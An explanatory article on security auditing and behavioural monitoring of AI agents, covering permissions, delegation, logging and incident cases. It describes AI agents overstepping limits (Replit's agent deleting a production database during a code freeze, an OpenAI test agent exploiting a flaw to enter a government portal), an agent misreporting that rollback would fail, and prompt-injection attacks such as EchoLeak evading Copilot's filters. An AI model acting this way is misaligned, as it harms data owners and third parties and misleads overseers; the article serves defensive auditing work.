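# Security Auditing and Behavioural Monitoring of Deployed AI Agents

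## What does it mean to audit or monitor an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, match invoices and search internal files, which requires access to company data and usually some ability to change it. Auditing an agent means examining its permissions, data access, controls and recorded actions at a given time against stated criteria. Behavioural monitoring means continuously observing what the agent does in order to flag or stop actions outside its purpose or normal pattern.

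The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its June 2026 brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that "agent" has no settled definition. Its working definition is a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. Their range runs from a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps, to a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide on. A conventional model audit is enough for the classifier.

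Agents are already common in large companies, though the figures are imprecise. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted between May 4 and June 8, 2026, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with $1 billion or more in annual revenue (595 people) reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations (1,035 people), the share was 22%. Each answer is one person's description of their employer, and scaling agents in a single function is enough to count. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that IT was the leading function across all respondents, at only 12%. Official statistics help little so far. The UK's Office for National Statistics put AI use at about 35% of businesses with ten or more staff in June 2026, but the technologies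 it lists do not include agents as a category.

### Inside one run

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs instructions from the company that runs it, tools it can call, credentials that make other systems accept those calls, and often a memory that carries notes from one task to the next. Another program connects these parts. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this program the harness in *When Agents Act Unwatched* and stress that permissions, records and stopping points are part of it, not of the model.

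A retailer might run a support agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up customer records, sends email and issues refunds of up to $200. Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The harness combines the ticket, the retailer's instructions, any stored notes and a description of the available tools into one block of text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to an outside program. Here it names the lookup tool and the order number. The harness checks the request against any rules the retailer has set, attaches the credential and sends it to the customer database, which the model can't access directly. The database returns the order, the harness adds that result to the text, and the model runs again. The model then outputs a request for a $60 refund, followed by an email to the customer and a message that the task is complete. The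 ordered record of all these steps is called the trace.

An auditor should find out whether the $200 limit is set in the model's instructions or in the refund tool. If the limit is only in the instructions, the model will usually comply but may sometimes exceed it. If the refund tool rejects any amount above $200, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. The Forum's brief calls this second kind of control deterministic and recommends placing such limits outside the agent's reasoning, where no text can override them. But the limit applies to each refund separately, so fifty wrongful refunds of $200 would cost the retailer $10,000 without any single call breaking the rule.

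Somebody might well try for those fifty refunds, because strangers write the tickets. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A ticket might contain, below an ordinary complaint, a line telling the agent to look up other customers and email their details to an outside address. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable mark to separate them. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same attack on a personal email agent and, borrowing a test from practitioners, says that danger rises sharply when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent has all three by design. The retailer cannot stop reading tickets, but it can restrict outgoing email to the address on the customer's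 file, which is enough to block the attack in this example.

That restriction applies least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The support agent would have a lookup that returns only the record of the customer on the ticket, and a payment credential that can refund an order but not transfer money elsewhere. The rule is well established but harder to apply to agents, because their needs change from step to step. The Forum lists permissions that start and end with each task as an open research question, and notes that they fit badly with recurring jobs, which are much of what people want agents for.

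Delegation is the passing of authority from a person or program to an agent, or from one agent to another. The retailer delegates to the support agent, which might hand refund cases to a specialised sub-agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists questions for reviewing such an arrangement: whether a reviewer can read what authority the sub-agent received, whether that authority is narrower than the parent agent's, and whether revoking a task stops pending calls or only calls that have yet to start. If revocation stops only calls that have yet to start, a manager who spots a fraudulent ticket cannot use it to stop a refund that is already pending.

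### Testing, auditing, monitoring, investigating

People use the word "audit" loosely in this field. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that "auditing agentic AI" can mean reviewing a company's agents, or auditors using agents to check something else. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, which is close to what an incident investigator does. Vendors sell "audit" features that mostly store logs. It helps to separate four jobs by who does them and when.

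Model testing happens before release and is the responsibility of the developer, meaning the organisation that builds the model or the agent product. Its staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, run the model through set tasks and staged attacks. The result is a set of scores and often a published report. The retailer plays no part. A test may show how often the model follows injected instructions in a laboratory, but it cannot show that the retailer later gave the agent a payment credential with no upper limit. Shi and DiFranzo similarly point out that a model can do well on a benchmark while the harness around it grants credentials too broadly.

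An agent audit starts with the retailer's own installation. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent in its own business. Its security or internal audit team, or an outside firm it hires, can audit the agent before it goes live and again at intervals or after a major change. The auditor reads the configuration, lists what each credential actually permits, tries a $201 refund in a test environment, samples past runs and reports findings against the criteria. The audit is independent only if the auditor did not build the agent and does not run or monitor it. The report describes the agent as it was at the time of the audit, so if the retailer swaps the model the following week, the findings no longer describe the system in use.

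Monitoring runs for as long as the agent does. The retailer's operations or security staff do it, usually with a vendor's software, and it produces alerts, blocked calls and a growing store of records. It can catch what a yearly audit would miss, such as thirty refunds to one card within an hour, each under $200. Timing matters a lot because, as Shi and DiFranzo observe, a checkpoint that appears after a payment is made or a message is sent records consent too late. Monitoring also covers only the software it is set up to watch, so if staff copy the agent's output into another system that drops the technical details, the monitor can no longer trace it.

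Investigation begins once something has gone wrong. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it; the next day the recipient reports that the message disclosed information it should not have. The deployer's incident team, often with help from the developer and the tool providers, then has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. The team produces a timeline, a finding of cause and a list of repairs. A policy check might have blocked the agent's first draft, after which the agent reworded it and got a human's approval. If the log holds only the sent message, the investigator cannot tell whether the first draft passed the check or the agent got around the rule by retrying. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on any rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or nobody can decide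 because the record lacks a necessary field. Investigators cannot add that field afterwards, so the deployer has to create audit records (structured, tamper-evident entries that show what an agent did and on whose authority) while the agent is running.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

Responsibility for an agent is split among several organisations, none of which sees the whole system. In the retailer's case, the split is roughly as follows.

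| Party | In the example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The laboratory behind the model; the firm behind the agent product | Training and test results; usage on its own servers, within its contracts | The model's behaviour, built-in safeguards, product defaults |
| Deployer | The retailer | Tickets, customer records, instructions, permissions, its own logs | Instructions, tools, credentials, limits, approval steps, and whether the agent runs at all |
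| Tool provider | The payment company, the email service | Calls that reach its service, but rarely the ticket behind them | What a credential permits, and the results that the model reads |
| Monitoring vendor | A firm whose software receives the agent's activity | Whatever the retailer connects to it | Alerts and policy decisions; it can block calls only where the retailer has built that in |
| Independent auditor | An outside firm with no role in the agent | The documents, logs and test access that the retailer grants | Nothing in the running system; it issues findings |

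The Frontier Model Forum divides the duties along similar lines. It asks developers to anticipate how customers will deploy their models and to keep working on defences against prompt injection. It asks deployers to isolate the agent's environment, apply least privilege, watch for anomalous behaviour, validate inputs and outputs and, "where appropriate", keep audit logs. Users also share responsibility because they grant and revoke permissions, and a failure does more damage the more trust they have extended. This allocation looks broadly right, even coming from a body of developers that might be expected to push work towards customers, because only the retailer knows that its agent should not email strangers. Governments also address the organisations that adopt agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States,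 Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells them to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance".

The tool provider's row involves a risk that is easy to miss. A tool's output goes straight into the text the model reads, so an attacker who compromises the tool can inject instructions as well as run malicious code. Even if the retailer has checked its own configuration thoroughly, it may still inherit a weakness from a supplier.

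A monitoring product's coverage depends on how the customer connects it to the agent. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes the launch of one such product, from the security firm Arcjet. The software can take in prompts, the parameters of tool calls, session data and identities, and a customer can set acceptable bounds for refund values. Arcjet returns a decision before the action executes, and the customer's application then stops the operation, asks a human or sends an explanation back to the agent. If a programmer forgot to connect a refund path to Arcjet, refunds made through that path would get no decision. The article is a product announcement and reports no test of how often the decisions are right.

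The independent auditor has the least power over the agent and depends most on others for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a yes-or-no judgement of independence is too crude here, so they grade three things from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, whether an AI system used in the audit shares components with the agent under audit, and whether the agent, its provider or its host could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even if its staff are honest, an outside firm that the retailer pays scores poorly on the evidence when it works from logs that the agent's provider controls.

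Shared components matter because systems built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose the support agent and an AI checker each miss a given kind of injected instruction with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 20% and the misses are uncorrelated, 4 attacks in 100 get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 do, and with perfect correlation, 20 do, so the checker adds nothing. Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them is worth at most two independent checkers. Ghanem and Al-Bander model a conventional internal audit that uses an in-house team, a second agent and the provider's logs, and calculate that it surfaces 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They chose the values for the shared failures and the team's willingness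 to report, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not measure a real audit. They also say that even a top grade does not certify an agent as safe, correct or compliant, and that a perfectly independent but badly designed audit produces findings that are well supported but irrelevant.

The table has no row for customers, although the agent acts on their money and data. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund has little information beyond public documents. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to find out how much an outsider could learn. Tool access was clearly visible in 40 and records of actions in 37. Only 6 clearly showed where a person or policy could interrupt the agent, 4 showed whether anyone independent checked the result, 2 showed how to undo an action, and 1 showed how an affected person could contest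 it. These counts don't measure how common such controls are across the industry, because companies may well have controls they don't publish, and the researchers chose documents rich in technical detail.

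## How does monitoring an agent differ from traditional application security?

The retailer had a security programme long before it had a support agent. Its web shop and old refund form are ordinary applications. Programmers specified in advance how the software handles each input, and security staff check that the code, accounts and network allow nothing else.

Some traditional application security work happens before release. Code scanners search for known kinds of fault, such as form input that reaches the database unchecked, and compare the application's outside libraries with lists of published vulnerabilities. Penetration testers, who are paid to break in, then attack the running application and report how far they got. If they can open another customer's order by changing a number in the web address, a programmer fixes the fault and the testers try again. Once the fix works, the same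 attempt fails every time.

Other controls operate while the application runs. Access control ties each account to a set of permissions, so a warehouse worker's login can't issue refunds. Firewalls accept or refuse network traffic according to its source, destination and type. Data-loss prevention software inspects outgoing email, uploads and copied files for sensitive content, such as what looks like a list of card numbers. A central tool, usually sold as security information and event management (SIEM), collects the logs from all these systems and applies rules to them. For example, ten failed logins followed by a success might raise an alert. User-behaviour analytics adds a baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for each employee. If an accounts clerk downloads 4,000 customer files at 3 a.m., the software flags the download as unusual for her, even if it breaks no access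 rule.

Traditional security already includes a form of behavioural monitoring. It works because a program can only do what its code provides for, and because people are slow and have habits. But an agent is a program whose sequence of actions nobody wrote in advance, and it can work through a thousand tickets overnight.

### What changes when a model chooses the actions

An ordinary program usually gives the same result when given the same input and stored data, so passing a test is good evidence of how it will behave later. An agent might refund a customer in response to a ticket on Monday, then ask for a photograph in response to an identical ticket on Tuesday. This happens partly because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually picks among them partly at random. The notes in the agent's memory and the search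 results it receives also differ between runs.

Testing an agent therefore means sampling its behaviour. Suppose the support agent breaks a refund rule in 1 run out of 500. A tester who tries 100 tickets has an 82% chance of seeing no violation (0.998^100), and needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 2,000 tickets a day, the live agent would break the rule about four times daily. Rare failures may only show up at that volume, which is a strong reason to monitor agents in operation.

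An agent can follow instructions that an attacker has placed in the data it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Traditional applications have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. Programs can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that prompt injection has no equally reliable cure, because prompts are free-form language. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading developers,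 in which participants tried such attacks on 13 models. The organiser, Gray Swan, was still holding rounds in August 2026, with a US government centre among its partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

A monitoring team therefore has to record what the agent read as well as what it did. The old refund form's $60 payout can be explained without the full text of the complaint, but that text may be the whole explanation for what an agent did.

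Misuse of an agent is also hard to detect because the agent has valid credentials. Access control checks which account is making a request and whether it is allowed to, but not why. If an injected instruction makes the support agent look up the wrong customer, the database may receive a correct credential and a permitted query, and the log entry looks like any other. Stolen passwords create the same problem, and user-behaviour analytics exists largely to detect their use. But many of its usual signals, such as an unfamiliar device, an odd hour or a login from another country, are of little use for monitoring an agent that works from the same server day and night.

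Whether an agent breaks in when it uses a key that somebody left exposed depends on the owner's policy, so a log of valid requests can't settle the question. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key during internal training and evaluation and used it to query a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health, according to a company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). They retrieved configuration data and aggregate survey statistics, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible. Days earlier, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had described the agents' contact with this department and two other bodies as "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

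The order of steps can also cause harm. The support agent is supposed to look up customers, open order histories, write summaries and send email. If it does all four and emails a stranger, that is a data breach, but a control that checks one request at a time may approve every step. SIEM rules can link events, but only in combinations that someone has anticipated. That was manageable in the old refund program because the programmer had fixed most of the order, such as putting the payment screen after the order screen. An agent with 12 tools has nearly 3 million possible sequences of six calls, even before the contents of each call vary. A monitor therefore has to check each new call against all the earlier ones in the run.

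Finally, the agent can change while the retailer's code stays the same. If the developer updates the model behind the agent, a code scanner finds nothing new in the retailer's software. But last quarter's penetration test was run on a different system, and monitoring against the old baseline may flag harmless new behaviour or miss harmful behaviour. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, which postpones the problem. Ordinary online software also changes without its customers' consent, but its supplier can usually list the functions an update affects, whereas nobody can list in advance the tickets a new model will handle differently.

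### EchoLeak, 2025

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. The attacker only had to send an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and place confidential text in its answer. The employee's software then sent that text to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. As Reddy and Gujral describe it, the employee would have seen at most a broken link or image.

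Microsoft had several controls against this kind of attack, but this one got past them all. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions but missed those that read like normal mail. A filter removed outside links from answers but did not recognise every kind of link. A browser policy blocked contact with unapproved domains, but a Microsoft service on the approved list could relay the data. Ordinary email security had little to detect because the message carried no malware. Copilot needed no extra permission because it could already read whatever the employee could read.

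Reddy and Gujral propose, among other measures, keeping outside senders' text separate from internal documents and labelling it as having no authority. Copilot would then ignore some relevant information, and the label helps only to the extent that the model follows it. A deterministic rule on outputs looks more dependable. It would prevent an answer drawn from internal files from triggering an automatic request to any outside address, directly or through a relay.

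A customer's standard monitoring tools would probably not have caught the leak, because the traffic went to an approved Microsoft service. Where the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the customer may see even less. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, also from 2025, in which the request carrying the data was sent from the service's side. A company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might have had no trace of it. Catching such a leak requires either monitoring where the agent runs or access to the supplier's records.

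Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, about four months later, and the details became public on June 11. Customers did not have to install anything, which is an advantage of software that the vendor can change without them. Microsoft reported no known attack on a customer, so the case shows how long the repair took but not how quickly a company would notice a real theft. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

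### The database that Replit's agent deleted, 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a programming platform. Although he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. No attacker was involved. The control in place was a written instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

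An alert would have come too late, because a deletion can finish before anyone reads the alert. A monitor that held destructive commands until a person approved them could have stopped the deletion. Replit chose a simpler remedy. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, so that an agent working on new code does not touch live data. Fortune (2025) also lists improvements to rollback, which restores an earlier state of the data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

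According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said the separation would prevent such a deletion "categorically". That is a reasonable claim for an agent in development, provided the separation is complete. The separation doesn't help the retailer, because its support agent has to work on live orders.

Lemkin, the agent's user, noticed the loss himself and posted about it on July 18. It is unclear how long the database had been gone by then. The agent's first response was that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. It also generated an explanation that it had "panicked" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. None of this is evidence of what happened inside the system, because a model generates an account of its own conduct the same way it generates any other text, and here the claim about the rollback was wrong. An ordinary program's crash message may be useless, but it rarely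 includes confident bad advice on recovery. An investigator should start from the database's own logs.

### The Medicare portal, 2026

The agent that entered an Australian government portal in June 2026 was an experimental OpenAI model, not a deployed product. OpenAI was running it in training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. One of its tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to the statement in IT-Online, the model was supposed to use published statistics.

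The agent had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. It found a flaw in the portal that let it send commands to the server without an account, and it read internal files and created a small test file.

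OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It first told the agency by email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (September 28, 2026), listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

The portal's controls refused some requests, but Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said the agent found a way around them. The portal was an outdated system, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier runs. The company began that review after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

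| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
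| September 24 | The government announces the breach | 97 |

Detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling the agency. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported Albanese's statement that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the intrusion.

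From the government's side, this was an intrusion like any other, and ordinary security work might have prevented it. A penetration test could have found the flaw beforehand, and Services Australia's own testers helped confirm it once the agency knew where to look. A server rule could have flagged a new file created through a public reporting page.

OpenAI's simplest remedy was to block live internet access in these research environments. Its models now get stored copies of web pages instead, so an agent there should have no live portal to attack. The company also says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. This is OpenAI's own assessment, though one later case supports it. Kwon told the inquiry that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits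 response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is far better than the 83 days in the earlier case. But one success doesn't show how many intrusions the monitoring misses, and the monitoring did not prevent the New South Wales hack.

OpenAI could make the late discovery only because it had kept records of its runs. The review behind the Medicare finding covered billions of them. By October the company was using around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to go through about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Few deployers could afford a similar search, which is a good reason to check runs as they happen.

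A company's firewalls and access controls mainly protect its own systems from outsiders. In this case, the agent harmed somebody else, and the organisation running it had the best evidence. Deployers that give an agent a web browser and a hard question need to watch what it does to other people's systems as well as their own.

### How much of this is new?

A security engineer could fairly object that all three incidents have old remedies. Reddy and Gujral map each step of EchoLeak to controls in a general catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including input validation, least privilege, limits on information flow between systems, and the content of audit records. Separating development from live data is elementary practice, and Replit adopted it only after the deletion. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". The trick at the centre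 of prompt injection also has a precedent. Since the 1980s, engineers have used the term "confused deputy" for a program that somebody else manipulates into misusing its legitimate authority.

The objection is largely right about least privilege, isolation and logging, which carry over to agents and would have prevented or limited much of the damage described here. It is weaker on input validation. Engineers have a method that works for database fields, but for an email in plain English they have only classifiers that catch some attacks, so the catalogue lists input validation without a reliable way to do it. Least privilege and isolation also make agents less useful. Copilot is useful because an employee can ask it about anything in their files, and a version restricted to a few folders would leak less but couldn't answer as many questions. Similarly, an isolated agent that sees only stored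 web pages can research a flight but can't book one.

Even so, some of the claimed novelty is marketing. Reddy and Gujral's title presents EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, though it was a controlled demonstration with no known victims. A product that rejects refunds above a set amount is enforcing a spending limit, whatever the vendor calls it. The retailer's SIEM probably already has alerts for failed logins or bulk downloads. Buyers can reasonably ask which of a product's detections would work equally well on an ordinary program's logs, and decline to pay twice for those.

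Older tools are much less suited to connecting what an agent read with what it then did across a whole run, and to judging whether its actions fit the task. That judgement is difficult and will sometimes be wrong, so the retailer should first limit the damage a wrong judgement can do. If the support agent's credential can't reach the payroll database, the retailer doesn't have to rely on a monitor to catch an improper payroll query in time.

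## How are an agent's permissions and data access audited?

An access audit establishes which systems and data an agent can reach and whether its task requires that access. The auditor finds the company's agents and names an owner for each, then lists each agent's credentials and tools, works out what they allow in practice, and compares the result with the agent's task. The auditor also traces where data could flow and tests whether the company can withdraw the access quickly before writing up the findings.

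### Finding the agents and their owners

The IT department's list of agents is a poor starting point for an audit, because staff also set up agents on their own. A marketing manager can connect one to her mailbox by clicking "allow" once, and a supplier may add one to the retailer's existing software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "shadow agent" for an unregistered agent that can call tools.

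Shadow agents still leave traces in other systems. *AI Agent Posture Management* (Patel, 2026) suggests looking for accounts that cloud platforms issue to programs, outside applications that users have allowed to access their accounts, and API keys, which are passwords for software. Invoices from model developers and network traffic to their servers may reveal more agents. Vendors sell products that automate the search, but an auditor can do much of it with logs the company already has.

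In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry association, 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. The Paypers reports that the survey covered 418 IT and security professionals and that Token Security, a security company, commissioned it. Respondents could not report agents they had yet to discover, so their answers presumably concern agents that were discovered late.

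Each agent then needs an owner, a named person rather than a department, who can say what it is for, approve changes and switch it off. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, asked 228 IT and security professionals which team decides how agents log in and what they can reach. The most common answers were security (28%), development (21%) and IT (19%), while 9% said there was no clear owner. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire. An agent that nobody claims is itself an audit finding. If it does nothing critical, suspending its credential for a day will often prompt its owner to come forward.

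OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording each agent's owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can access, and the actions it can take. The form should be short, because *Authorization Architectures* warns that heavy governance leads people to use agents without disclosing them. An employee given a long questionnaire may well avoid it by deciding that her email assistant doesn't count as an agent.

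### Whose identity does the agent use?

The auditor next lists the agent's tools and the credential each one uses. An agent can log in to other systems in several ways, which differ in how much access they give and in what an auditor can later learn from the logs.

| Login | What the agent can do | What the log shows | Effect of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account, which several programs use | Whatever any of those programs needs | The account, but not which program acted | Stops the other programs too |
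| An employee's own login | Whatever the employee can do | The employee | Locks out the employee too |
| The agent's own account | What the company gave this agent | The agent, but not necessarily who asked | Stops only this agent |
| A token issued on a user's behalf | The part of the user's rights that the token covers | User and agent, if the token names both | Ends this grant, sometimes only when the token expires |

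Agents often act through shared accounts or a person's login. Baron asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts and let respondents give several answers. The most common answer, at 52%, was an account belonging to an application or running program, while 43% named a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% a human user's identity. Only 32% said they could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary says the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" the two, which overstates the result because that group would also include anyone who can usually tell them apart.

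Tokens that let an agent act on a user's behalf mostly rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to another without sharing a password. Suppose a clerk wants the agent to answer messages from her work mailbox. The mail service shows her the permissions the agent is requesting, such as reading and sending mail, and she approves them. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the harness attaches to each call. The service checks each time that the token is valid and covers the operation.

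The approved scope is usually too broad to limit an agent to one task. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, a scope such as "send email" specifies neither the task nor the permitted recipients. A token issued for answering one customer can therefore also be used to email a stranger. An OAuth extension can carry details of a specific transaction, but it helps only if the receiving service interprets and enforces them.

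OpenAI recommends creating a token for each task, tied to the user and the running agent, and exchanging it for short-lived credentials that each cover one resource and action. It also advises keeping credentials out of the text the model reads, where an injected instruction could make the model reveal them.

### When an agent acts for someone else

An agent that works for many people raises the question of whose rights apply. Let U be the set of things the user may do and A the set of things the agent may do. Suppose a trainee at the retailer asks the support agent for help, and the sets are as follows:

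U = {read tickets, read orders, send email}

A = {read tickets, read orders, issue refunds, export the customer list}

The agent should act with only the permissions that appear in both sets, U ∩ A, which here are reading tickets and reading orders. If the agent used all of A instead, the trainee could get the customer list just by asking the agent for it. The database would reject the request under her own credential but accept it under the agent's. This is the confused deputy problem from the previous section.

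Using all of U is no better. When the finance director asks the agent to summarise a ticket, an instruction hidden in the ticket could make the agent use the director's right to approve payments. The intersection excludes this right because the agent doesn't have it.

In practice, many companies seem to apply either the user's permissions or the agent's, but not both. When Baron asked what typically determines an agent's access, 23% of respondents said the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% said the agent's own. To limit access to what both sets permit, the database or a gateway in front of it must receive both identities. If the harness logs in with a service account and doesn't pass on a trainee's name, the database can't distinguish her request from a director's. An auditor can test this by logging in as a trainee and asking the agent for something only a manager may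 see.

The rule needs adjusting when the request comes from a customer. Customers can't issue refunds, so a strict intersection would leave the support agent unable to issue one either. The retailer has to give the agent that power and use the customer's identity to limit which orders the agent can refund. The auditor then checks whether the agent, while working on one customer's ticket, can read or refund another customer's order.

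With a chain of agents, the same reasoning gives U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, so each agent can pass on less authority than it received but never more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how this limit can fail. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives the sub-agent's valid credential and makes the payment. The service identified the caller correctly, but nothing in the request showed that the user had only asked for a summary.

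Some tokens, such as macaroons, can prevent this. An agent can add restrictions to a macaroon before handing it on, such as a single recipient or a five-minute limit, and later holders can't remove them. This works well inside one organisation, but a receiving service in another organisation may not recognise the restrictions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists delegation between agents among the open problems in its identity work.

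Even a correct intersection can allow more access than the task needs, so some researchers also limit permissions by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The argument is sound for tasks that staff assign but weaker for the support agent, because its tasks arrive as tickets from strangers, and a manipulated ticket could seem to require more access.

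### What the agent can reach, and what it needs

A list of credentials doesn't show what an agent can reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that it can cause the system to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. The paper's example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub through an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. Attackers could exploit the extra access. In one reported case, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

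The auditor works out effective authority by following the connections from one system to the next. If the support agent has a tool that runs commands on a server, it can probably read the files there, and one of them may contain the password to another system. If one does, the auditor adds that system to the list and checks what the agent could reach from it.

The next step is to compare the permissions the agent has with the ones it needs. For example, the retailer might have given the support agent 40 permissions, and the logs might show that it used 6 of them in the past 90 days: reading tickets, looking up customers, reading orders, issuing refunds, sending email and closing tickets. The other 34 (85%) would then be unused, including permissions to export the customer list and edit customers' contact details.

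That figure is easy to calculate but doesn't reflect the agent's largest exposure. Looking up customers counts as one used permission, yet it gives the agent access to 2 million records when each ticket needs only one. The agent handles 2,000 tickets a day, or 180,000 in 90 days, so it needs at most 9% of the records in that time. Removing all 34 unused permissions would leave the 2 million records as exposed as before. A better fix is a lookup that takes the ticket number and returns the matching customer's record. Software outside the model has to do the matching, because if the model supplies the customer number, an injected instruction can make it supply a different one.

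An auditor also can't simply recommend deleting every unused permission. A task that comes up once a year, such as a product recall, has about a 25% chance of falling within a given 90-day window. Some permissions exist for emergencies, such as reversing a mistaken refund. Others come in a bundle that the tool provider doesn't split. On a shared account, another program may depend on a permission the agent doesn't use. The auditor should ask the owner about each unused permission. If the owner says "we might need it", the retailer can remove the permission and grant it for an hour when it is needed.

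Agents sometimes use permissions they don't need, so their logs can make excess access look justified to an auditor who treats every used permission as necessary. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

A drawback of tight limits is that the agent has to keep asking for more permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who approves nearly everything is unlikely to study each one. Parkinson and colleagues propose starting the agent with a small set of permissions and letting it obtain more for a short time, at a price that rises with the power of the permissions it already holds. They present this as a design and leave open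 how well it would work.

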